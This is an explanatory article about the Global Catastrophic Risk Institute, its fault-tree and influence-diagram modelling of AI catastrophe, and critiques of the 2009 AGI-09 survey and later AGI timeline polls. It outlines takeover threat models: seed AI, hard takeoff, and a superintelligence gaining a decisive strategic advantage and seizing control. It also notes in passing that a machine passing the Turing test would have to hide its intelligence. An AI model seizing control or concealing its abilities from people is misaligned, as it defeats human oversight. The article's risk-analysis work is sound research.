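# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Early Models of AI Catastrophe by Small Think Tanks

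## The institute, the risk it studies and the tools it uses

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies events that could wreck human civilization, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and runaway artificial intelligence. Risk analysts Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. They were among the first to analyze an AI takeover the way engineers analyze an accident at a nuclear power plant, by diagramming everything that would have to go wrong and trying to estimate how likely each part is.

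### How GCRI began and who has paid for it

Baum and Barrett met through the Society for Risk Analysis, which GCRI calls the leading academic and professional society for the study of risk. Baum says in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the idea for an institute came from a conversation at the society's 2010 annual meeting. The two launched it the following year. Baum was still finishing a geography doctorate on how climate change assessments discount costs across space and time. He had previously studied optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering. Barrett, whose field is risk and policy analysis, became director of research.

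Baum and Barrett could have joined the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, run by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which worked on the mathematics of building a safe AI. But Baum (2015) explained on a web forum for effective altruists (people who try to do good by evidence and calculation) that they had seen no institute capable of working across all the risks with rigorous risk analysis. He said Bostrom's group was more philosophical than GCRI, and that Oxford roughly handled theory while GCRI handled application. GCRI did no technical AI research.

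Their training in risk analysis led them to ask which events would have to happen before a very intelligent machine could seize control, how likely each one was, and where someone could most easily interrupt the sequence. A philosopher might instead argue that such a machine could have reasons to seize control. Analysts normally answer questions about likelihood and prevention from records of past accidents, but there are none for an AI takeover. *AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016) quotes Baum as saying, "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before." So GCRI collected the scattered arguments and expert opinions and arranged them in an explicit structure, so that readers could at least see where the uncertainty lay.

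GCRI did all this with very few staff and little money. In 2015 Baum was the only full-time employee and there was no office. For 2018 GCRI reported about one and a half full-time workers, a budget of around $140,000, six research papers and outreach to the US Congress on AI and national security. It was asking donors for $1.5 million to grow. The team peaked at five in 2021 and 2022, but by the end of 2024 only Baum was left. He wrote in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that he took full responsibility for this and that disbanding had been among the options. Barrett had just left to become a senior technical advisor at the US Department of Homeland Security's National Risk Management Center. He could not stay on as director of research while holding a government post, but he remains an advisor to GCRI.

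Money explains some of this. Most institutional funders have programs on only one risk at a time, Baum complained in 2015, which is bad news for an institute that wants to compare them all. Judging by the partial list of grants in Baum (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, AI paid most of the bills:

- The Department of Homeland Security gave $185,000 between 2013 and 2016, mostly for studies of catastrophic risk from emerging technologies.
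- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave $100,000 in 2015 for work on superintelligence, out of money from Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The grant helped pay for ASI-PATH, GCRI's fault tree of AI catastrophe.
- The Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation, the largest donor on the list, gave $975,000 between 2017 and 2022, all of it for work on AI.

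Another regular supporter was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It had granted GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*. Its support then declined. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $53,000 for GCRI, in a round worth $19 million. GCRI does not appear in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), though it may not have applied.

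Since April 2025 Baum has been writing a series of articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk. Baum (2026) says he was prompted by the 2024 US election and the Trump administration that followed, which he feared had raised the danger of both catastrophe and the loss of democracy. Experts like him, he writes, have mostly given politically neutral analysis straight to government officials, which excludes ordinary citizens and builds no political power to use when officials go wrong. His own institute grew up supplying such analysis, so the criticism applies to it too. He proposes helping to organize citizens, with technical expertise informing what they fight for. He also still writes about AI, and published a commentary on AI risk and strategy in April 2026 and another on AI and cybersecurity that July.

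### What the terms mean

People in the field define "global catastrophic risk" in different ways, as Seth Baum explains in *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Some definitions include events like the Second World War, which did enormous damage without much altering humanity's long-run development, while others cover only lasting harm. Definitions of "existential risk" vary too. Some people use it to mean the extinction of all humans, and others, including Bostrom, use it for anything that would greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants achieve. GCRI cares most about permanent harm. For its work, a global catastrophic risk needs to mean the risk of an event that would severely harm or destroy human civilization worldwide.

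Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability or better across a wide range of tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all or most respects. One way to reach ASI is to build a seed AI, which can start improving itself through better software or hardware, with each version building a more capable one. An AGI would presumably qualify as a seed AI, since humans can program AI and an AGI could do what humans do. A system that is very good at AI research but poor at most other things might also qualify. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) take this possibility from Bostrom.

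The takeoff is the period of self-improvement that leads from seed AI to ASI. Humans have time to intervene in a soft takeoff, but a hard takeoff is too fast for that. The speed matters for safety because in a hard takeoff the designers can't fix anything they got wrong before launch.

"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a technological or other advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. An ASI could have such an advantage without using it to cause a catastrophe, so Barrett and Baum treat gaining the advantage and causing the catastrophe as separate events. They assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not a catastrophe in itself. If that loss does count as a catastrophe, the same model gives a higher risk, because fewer things have to go wrong.

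### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an outcome to be avoided, called the top event, and works down through its causes. The analyst lists the events or conditions that could bring about the top event, then the causes of each of those, until every cause is simple enough to consider on its own. Logic gates connect each layer to the one above. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur to produce the event above them, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. Analysts had used fault trees to study nuclear power plants, homeland security and nuclear war before anyone drew one for AI.

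Take a cellar with two pumps on the night of a storm. Each pump has a 10% chance of failing, and either one can keep the cellar dry by itself. The cellar floods only if both fail, so the tree has an AND gate. If the two failures are independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about the other, the probabilities multiply:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now make the storm so heavy that the cellar needs both pumps. A single failure floods it, and the gate becomes an OR. The easy way to the answer is through the chance that neither pump fails:

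1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.19, or 19%.

Adding 10% and 10% gives 20%, which double-counts the nights when both pumps fail. With the same pumps and failure rates, the risk of a flood is 19 times as high under an OR gate as under an AND gate. Much of the argument over a fault tree is therefore about which gates belong in it, before anyone proposes a number.

The 1% figure holds only if the pumps fail independently, but two pumps in one cellar probably run off the same power line. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a power cut that stops both, and that each pump also has faults of its own that bring its total failure rate to 10%. Each pump is as reliable as before, but the shared power line raises the chance that both fail from 1% to about 5.3%.

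| How the two failures are related | Both pumps fail (AND) | At least one fails (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Shared power line, as above | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% |

Two general rules cover every row. The probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B *given that A has happened*. The probability of A or B is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of both. Multiplying the separate probabilities of A and B, as in the 1% calculation, is correct only when A does not affect the probability of B.

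When causes tend to occur together, an analyst who assumes they are independent will underestimate the probability of an AND gate's outcome, and the error grows as the gate gains conditions. Six conditions at 50% each have a joint probability of 1.6% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together. The two standard corrections are to estimate each probability assuming the earlier conditions hold, or to add the shared cause to the tree separately, as in "the cellar floods if the power goes out OR if (pump one breaks down AND pump two breaks down)". Both require some knowledge of how the causes are related. An analyst can get this for pumps by inspecting the wiring, but for an event that has never happened, the links between causes may be as obscure as the causes themselves.

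### Influence diagrams and expert elicitation

An influence diagram shows how things can go wrong, as a fault tree does, but also what people could do about it. It has nodes for uncertain events and for decisions, with arrows from each node to whatever it affects. Barrett and Baum liken it to a Bayesian network (a web of events whose probabilities depend on one another) with extra nodes whose values someone can choose. In the earlier example of the milder storm and the shared power line, the risk of a flood was 5.3%. The owner could pay for maintenance that halves each pump's own breakdowns, or buy a battery that takes over whenever the power fails. Maintenance would lower the risk to 5.1%, while the battery, if it always works, would lower it to 0.3%. GCRI wanted to make this sort of comparison for AI. In its project summary for the Future of Life Institute, it proposed to model actions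 such as a government requirement for safety measures, and to calculate how much each would help.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists when there are no adequate records. The analyst picks people with relevant knowledge and, ideally, differing views, and defines the event precisely enough that they all estimate the same thing. For example, the analyst might ask about the chance that something "stops within twelve hours of the first rain" instead of the chance that it "fails". Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and explains their reasoning. Some versions also include questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and give more weight to experts whose confidence matches their accuracy. These steps guard against vague wording and overconfidence, but they can't supply knowledge that the experts lack, and a good score on known questions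 is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing something without precedent.

An ordinary survey is a less structured way to do the same thing. Before GCRI existed, Baum helped run a survey on the future of AI among researchers at a 2009 conference. In 2024 the institute published a survey of 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19. GCRI complained in *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, September 2024* (2024) that the debate had until then relied on an ad hoc mix of whoever had spoken up.

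Baum told GiveWell in 2013 that the yearly probabilities in GCRI's detailed study of nuclear war between the United States and Russia ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how people would respond to a false alarm. He also raised the problem that if analysts publish an alarming estimate, people may act on it and change the probability.

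## The 2009 survey of researchers at the AGI-09 conference

In March 2009, two years before GCRI existed, Seth Baum surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Arlington, Virginia, with Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist prominent in the AGI field, and Goertzel's father Ted, a sociologist. They wanted expert estimates of when machines would match human intelligence and how likely that was to end badly. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) presented the highlights in h+, a transhumanist magazine. The full study, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), appeared in a forecasting journal the next year.

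Most AI researchers at the time worked on systems for one narrow task. AGI-09 was for the minority who wanted to build machines with general intelligence, and the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* describe it as part of the only major conference series devoted solely to that goal. It received 67 paper submissions. About 100 people attended, according to *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009), so the survey reached roughly a fifth of them.

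### How the survey worked

Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics: six doctoral students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Six led research, three at independent AI organizations and three at information technology organizations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was a senior administrator at a nonprofit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

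The survey used a questionnaire adapted from climate science, where Morgan, Adams and Keith had used it to ask scientists about aerosol forcing, the effect of fine airborne particles on how much of the sun's energy the Earth keeps. Their study was a proper expert elicitation of the kind GCRI would later favor. The date of the first human-level AI depends partly on what people decide to do in the meantime, and nobody can measure it, whereas aerosol forcing has a true value today and better measurements can narrow the range of estimates.

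Respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: doing third-grade schoolwork (the level of a nine-year-old), passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans. For each milestone they gave a best estimate and four other dates, by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. The additional dates showed how uncertain each respondent was. Two people might both answer "2040" even if one would be astonished to see it happen after 2050 and the other thought it could easily take until 2150.

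The respondents estimated the dates again, assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year. Other questions covered the software and physical form of the first AGIs, whether building one would require quantum computing, whether a computer emulation of a brain would be conscious, and how likely AGI was to harm humanity.

Respondents filled in the forms on paper and not anonymously, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) note in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and the response rate is unknown. People may answer differently when a well-known figure in their small field will see their names. But the lack of anonymity also let the survey team ask individuals to explain their answers. The team emailed follow-up questions, which 18 of the 21 respondents answered, according to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

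### The dates

The median respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom give medians of 2030 for third-grade work and 2045 for Nobel-quality science, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives 2045 for superhuman AGI.

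| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade | Solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil | 2030 |
| Turing test | Pass as a human in conversation | 2040 |
| Nobel science | Produce research worthy of the prize | 2045 |
| Superhuman | Go beyond the human level | 2045 |

Median estimates don't show how divided respondents were on superhuman AI. The magazine printed a bar chart of their best estimates, and a blog post with the same title as the article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), counted the bars. Fifteen of the 21 respondents expected AI to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2040s. Eleven expected superhuman AI by then, while nine said it would never happen.

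The median of 21 answers is the eleventh when they are put in order. With the "never" answers placed last, the eleventh answer on superhuman AI is the latest date given by the eleven people who expected it by the end of the 2040s. That is consistent with a median of 2045, but if two of those eleven had said "never" instead, the median would have been "never". About half the group expected superhuman AI by mid-century and nearly all the rest ruled it out, so "the experts expected superhuman AI in 2045" describes the group poorly.

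It is also somewhat unclear what respondents meant by a "best estimate". The questionnaire had no 50% point, so AI Impacts treats the best estimates as 50% points, and finds that the other dates people gave mostly fit this reading. One respondent seems to have meant something else. A best estimate could also be the single most likely date, which tends to come earlier than the 50% point. For example, someone might put a 40% chance on the 2030s and spread the remaining 60% evenly over the following century. The 2030s would be the most likely decade, but the cumulative chance wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

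### Why a Nobel Prize might be easier than small talk

The researchers who ran the survey had expected more agreement on the order of the milestones. Every respondent put superhuman AI last or tied for last, but there was no consensus on the order of the other three. People learn to hold a conversation and do third-grade arithmetic decades before any of them do prize-winning science, but several respondents thought machines might reach these milestones in a different order.

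Their main argument was that the Turing test demands imitation as well as intelligence. To pass, a machine capable of Nobel-quality research would have to hide its intelligence and fake human irrationality and emotion. One respondent pointed out that human minds get bored, wander and think about sex, none of which helps with science. An engineer who wanted scientific results would have no reason to build in these traits. Another respondent said that better language processing might get a program through the third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third grader. In other words, a machine can meet a milestone without having the general ability that the milestone indicates in people.

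The respondent who brought up boredom and sex later identified himself in a blog post, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He had always assumed that the judges in a Turing test would understand psychiatry, the brain and AI well enough to expose a subhuman machine quickly. He was puzzled that 42% of respondents (nine of 21) expected AI to pass the test within ten to twenty years, when only 38% (eight) expected third-grade ability in that time, a difference of one person. He thought that perhaps too many of them had in mind ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that had convinced some people they were talking to a doctor.

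He was right that people had different tests in mind. Some respondents asked the authors which version was meant, and the authors told them to think of a one-hour conversation instead of a five-minute one, because a chatbot might get through five minutes on tricks. They gave this advice aloud to those who asked, and there is no telling what the others assumed. Later readers don't agree either. AI Impacts infers that the authors were thinking of ordinary social conversation, while Müller and Bostrom say they took the test to capture all of human intelligent behavior. On the first reading, 2040 is a forecast about chatbots. On the second it is a forecast about AGI. The gap has since become a practical one, because in 2025 researchers reported on five-minute tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as IEEE Spectrum describes in *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*

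### Designs and money

Respondents could choose among several ways to build an AGI: neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, or an integrative design that combined several of these. A strong majority favored the integrative design. Probability theory was the most popular single technique, but only a few people chose it. A handful were sure that robotics was the way to reach AGI soon, and the rest thought AGI could probably be built without it.

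Most respondents doubted that a huge increase in funding would help much, and their predicted dates moved by only a few years when they assumed one. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, or on tools that would take time to mature regardless of funding. Some thought $100 billion a year would slow progress, because scholars would turn to administration and chasing grants, and whoever controlled the money could suppress dissenting views. Several mentioned Japan's well-funded Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which had followed a single paradigm and failed. They preferred modest grants to many groups trying different approaches.

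Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts are very likely sincere, because the respondents stood to gain most from the money. This is reasonable, but what each respondent stood to gain depended on how the money was distributed. A crash program on one approach would have funded some researchers' preferred design and left the others out. Modest grants to a variety of groups would have suited the many small groups at the conference rather well.

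The result is also weakened by a misprint, noted by AI Impacts, in which some copies of the questionnaire had $1 billion instead of $100 billion. This may have mattered less than the size of the error suggests. The respondent with the blog thought $100 billion "a little rich" and believed that a well-designed project could almost certainly reach human-level AGI in ten years on $2 billion to $4 billion in total, so even $1 billion a year would have been more than enough. Someone who thought the obstacle was computing power might have answered the two versions very differently. With 21 people split between the versions, the effect of the misprint probably can't be separated from ordinary disagreement.

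### The question on harm

The authors asked for the probability of an outcome negative to humanity if an AGI passed the Turing test. They asked this for three scenarios, in which the first such AGI came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit.

Opinions varied widely. Four of the 21 researchers put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for every builder. The other 17 thought the risk depended on who built AGI first, but they disagreed about which builder was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself, while others worried about the people controlling it, which may be why the builder's identity mattered so much.

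These are conditional probabilities, and they don't add up to an estimate of the risk from AI. To get one, an analyst would have to weight each figure by the chance that the builder in question comes first:

P(harm) = P(open source first) × P(harm if open source) + P(military first) × P(harm if military) + P(company first) × P(harm if company)

A hypothetical respondent might put the risk at 10% if an open-source project builds AGI first, 70% if the military does and 20% if a company does. If the company has an 80% chance of being first and the other two have 10% each, the overall risk is 24%. If the military has the 80% chance instead and the company has 10%, the overall risk is 59%. AI Impacts' list of the survey's questions includes none about who was likely to be first, so the survey's figures can't be combined in this way without outside guesses.

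The weights hardly matter for the four most worried respondents, because all three of their estimates were above 60% and any weighted average of them would be too. The calculation covers only three possible builders of AGI, leaving out other countries' governments. It also has no separate category for university laboratories, although more than half the respondents were academics, and it assumes that someone builds AGI.

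"Negative to humanity" was also vague. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all decently paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues call this disruptive but not necessarily bad, and another respondent looked forward to great wealth and a long, early retirement for everyone. Someone else might well count the end of paid work as a disaster. An answer of 60% could therefore refer to human extinction, mass unemployment or a war. GCRI later defined global catastrophe much more narrowly, and the 2009 answers can't be converted to that definition.

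Still, the question was ahead of its time because it presented the danger as dependent on circumstances. It did not cover how the harm would come about or what might stop it, which an analyst needs to know to draw a fault tree. The two main authors, Goertzel and Baum, also did not come to share a view of the danger. Goertzel later disputed Nick Bostrom's arguments for it, while Baum's institute made it a main subject of study.

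### How much 21 enthusiasts can show

The respondents had chosen to work on AGI or take an interest in it, travel to a conference about it, and fill in a form. AI Impacts thinks they were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. A skeptical blog post, *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010), makes the same complaint and asks why anyone who thought AGI impossible would attend. Its author had also studied AI researchers and found that few expected AGI soon.

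Later surveys support the suspicion and give some idea of the size of the bias. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked several groups when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors. The groups differed more on whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance, against 50% for the most-cited authors. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at an event that included that year's AGI conference again gave earlier dates than people at two mainstream AI conferences, and were more certain of them.

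Researchers could be enthusiastic about AGI and still doubt that it would turn out well. The AGI group in the Müller and Bostrom survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, three times the figure from the most-cited authors. So the 2009 respondents may also have been more worried than a broader group of researchers would have been.

The sample was also small. Even if the 21 respondents were a random sample of some larger group of AGI researchers, there would be about a 97% chance that the group's true median lay between the sixth-earliest answer and the sixteenth. Fifteen people expected AI to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2040s, so the sixteenth answer is 2050 or later, or "never". Similarly, four worried people out of 21 would be compatible with anything from about 8% to 40% of the larger group being worried. A bigger sample would narrow these ranges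 but would not correct for the filters, because the respondents would still be AGI enthusiasts.

Some of the findings are more reliable than the predicted dates. If the sample leans toward people who believe in AGI, the respondents' doubts are more striking than their optimism. Nine people at a conference on building AGI thought it would never surpass humans. The disagreement about the order of the milestones is also informative, since the respondents had similar ambitions and had all thought about the subject before. The strength of their arguments doesn't depend on how many people made them.

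The published conclusions were mostly modest. Baum and colleagues conclude that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserves serious consideration. They had found that most respondents expected it within decades, and that even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance of some milestones in that time. Their conclusion can hold even if 2040 is wrong, since it requires only a probability high enough to be worth preparing for and some reason to think the respondents' judgment is better than guesswork. The survey could not provide that reason, and in the magazine article Goertzel and colleagues admit that expert opinion proves nothing about what will happen.

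They also wrote that their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls, from 2006 and 2007. In the 2006 poll, 82% of respondents said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence or would never do it. The skeptical blogger called their conclusion "simply without merit" on these grounds. The criticism is right about the supposed agreement with the 2006 poll, but too harsh on the narrower claim that a significant number of informed people expected AGI around the middle of the century. Most respondents at AGI-09 did expect it by then.

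## Other early polls on AGI timing and how their forecasts have fared

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated) lists 20 polls on when human-level AI would arrive, taken between 1972 and 2023 and including AGI-09. Most of the early ones were small and informal, and few organizers asked exactly the same question. Enough time has passed to check some of the answers.

### The polls from 1972 to 2013

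In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Fewer than a third expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Nearly a third said 50 years, and the rest said longer. AI Impacts points out that these answers don't fit the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. Michie also asked about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, according to Müller and Bostrom, and most of the others called it substantial.

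The next notable poll took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College 50 years after the workshop there that launched the field. Participants used wireless handsets to vote on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and 23 chose a shorter time.

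The audience included every living participant from the 1956 workshop, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Another vote from the same day makes the second warning more plausible. Asked when people would understand the mind's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, 44 of 89 voters chose 50 years or less, and only 21% said "never". Some gap between the answers is natural because understanding has to come before building, but the broad wording "every other aspect" probably accounts for some of the pessimism.

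In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 responses, far more than any other early poll, and roughly half gave a date before 2050. Klein worked with the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes his respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified nature. The poll is not much use despite its large sample, because nobody knows whom the respondents represent.

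Bostrom's institute in Oxford held a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, and 35 participants, about 41%, completed a survey. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates for its arrival were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought it would never happen.

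The Oxford respondents also gave probabilities for how things would turn out, and put most of the weight on "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Many individuals gave substantial probability to both extremes, so the group had not split into optimists and pessimists. In a 2011 blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?*, Sandberg wrote that a small study of a self-selected group proved nothing in particular. He noticed that the results fitted the AGI-09 and Klein polls, and suspected that the people who answer such surveys think about the subject in much the same way.

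Later that year, the filmmaker and writer James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed two questions to people who had attended the AGI-11 conference. Sixty of the more than 200 people who had registered replied. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. About 85% agreed that it would be a net positive for humankind. Respondents could define AGI however they liked. The second question allowed only "true" or "false", so someone who saw a 40% chance of disaster could honestly answer "true". Many complained about the options.

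Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human jobs and received 170 responses from four groups. Their survey was the most careful of the early ones. The table compares their results with those of other early polls that asked for probabilities, including a series of interviews by Alexander Kruel, about half of them with people working on AGI. Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

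| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
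| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

### Whether people at AGI conferences expect AGI sooner

The four groups in the Müller and Bostrom survey differ, but less than one might expect. Their median dates for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence lie within four years of each other, with the Greek researchers giving the earliest. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance is eight to ten years earlier than the others', but its date for a 90% chance is only five years earlier than that of the most-cited authors.

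The survey's headline result was a pooled median of 2040, but only the AGI attendees had a median earlier than 2048. They made up 42% of the sample because 65% of them replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. They had also just been to a conference that Müller and Bostrom hosted. With equal numbers from each group, the pooled date would probably have been later.

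Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a better test in 2018. They approached people at random at two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI conference. They got 119 complete responses from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. They avoided loaded terms like AGI by asking when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. They used a regression to separate the effect of the conference from the effects of respondents' jobs, regions and gender.

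For a single system able to do 90% of paid tasks, attending the Prague conference lowered the logarithm of the forecast, in years from 2018, by 0.687. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, that multiplies the forecast by

e^(−0.687) ≈ 0.50.

People in Prague expected such a system in about half as many years as similar people in Stockholm did. For 99% of tasks, the multiplier was 0.46. The effect was weaker for AI systems that could collectively do 50% of tasks, and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

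Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that the Prague attendees were less uncertain, but that may be mostly a result of how the researchers measured uncertainty, which was by the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates. Anyone who halves the number of years in all their forecasts also halves this gap, even though it stays just as wide relative to the forecasts. On the question about 90% of tasks, attending Prague lowered the logarithm of the gap by 0.705, almost exactly as much as it lowered the logarithm of the forecast, so the attendees had mainly moved the whole timeline closer.

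Conference attendance also leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. All the variables together accounted for about 16% of the variation in forecasts for 90% of tasks, and about 8% for 99%. Forecasts from two people at the same conference could easily differ by more than the gap between the two conferences.

A separate poll in Prague, by the companies GoodAI and SingularityNET, found that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years and another 28% within twenty. Only 2% said "never", compared with 41% at AI@50 (World Economic Forum, 2018).

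The early dates could come from bias or from knowledge. Self-selection affected AGI-09, and AI Impacts points out that people also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But it adds that AGI researchers probably have the most relevant expertise. In a 2016 review, Open Philanthropy thought that only the survey of most-cited authors, which had 29 respondents, avoided the main sampling problems, since the other polls mostly reached AGI enthusiasts, people outside AI, or whoever happened to be at an event.

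### Whether experts know any more than other people

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) make a harsher criticism that applies to all the groups, arguing that experts should be expected to do badly at forecasting the date of human-level AI. Research on expert judgment finds that people do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts, and soon learn whether they were right. A researcher who predicts AGI for 2045 gets no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the question down as far as possible, which is also the idea behind fault trees.

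They then looked at a database of AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Experts often disagreed by 50 years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

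The cynical explanation for the popularity of predictions that AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off to be proved wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this pattern. They found none for the rival theory that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

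In 2016 AI Impacts found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to separate the two groups actually recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. With the error corrected, the database no longer shows that experts are as bad as non-experts at forecasting AGI, though it doesn't show that they are good at it either.

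The comparison with failed predictions is also weak because, by 2012, a prediction could have failed only if its date had already passed. A 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not yet count as a failure, so the failed predictions were bound to be fairly short-term.

The polls do not fit the pattern of 15 to 25 years very well either. The median 50% date was 31 years away for the Turing test at AGI-09, 39 years away at Oxford and about 37 years away for the most-cited authors. Kruel's interviews do fit, at 23 or 24 years. The database contains predictions from people who chose to publish a date, and they may well favor dates near enough to be interesting. Polls also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date.

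The lack of feedback and the disagreement remain serious problems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about events that might happen within about three years, such as the arrival of self-driving cars. Of 157 experts, 41 (about a quarter) gave at least one answer of 0% or 100%, calling an uncertain near-term event either impossible or inevitable.

### What researchers have forecast since

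From 2016 onward, larger surveys went to people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. The 2016 survey had 352 responses and a median of 45 years for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than doing most professions as well as a typical person, which may account for some of the later dates. The wording also had a large effect. When respondents were asked when AI would outperform humans at all jobs, the median was 120 years, though the two questions should logically have had much the same answer.

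These surveys also allow a rough test of the old joke that AI is always 20 years away, which implies that the forecast date should recede as time passes. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that a 2019 survey gave nearly the same overall date as the 2016 one, around 2060. But among those who took part in both surveys, the combined date moved 14 years later in three years, from 2062 to 2076.

The forecast date was still 2060 in the 2022 survey, but it moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey is the newest researcher survey on AI Impacts' list and had 1,714 answers to this question. The date for full automation of all occupations also moved up, but only to 2116, so researchers still gave very different answers to two similar questions.

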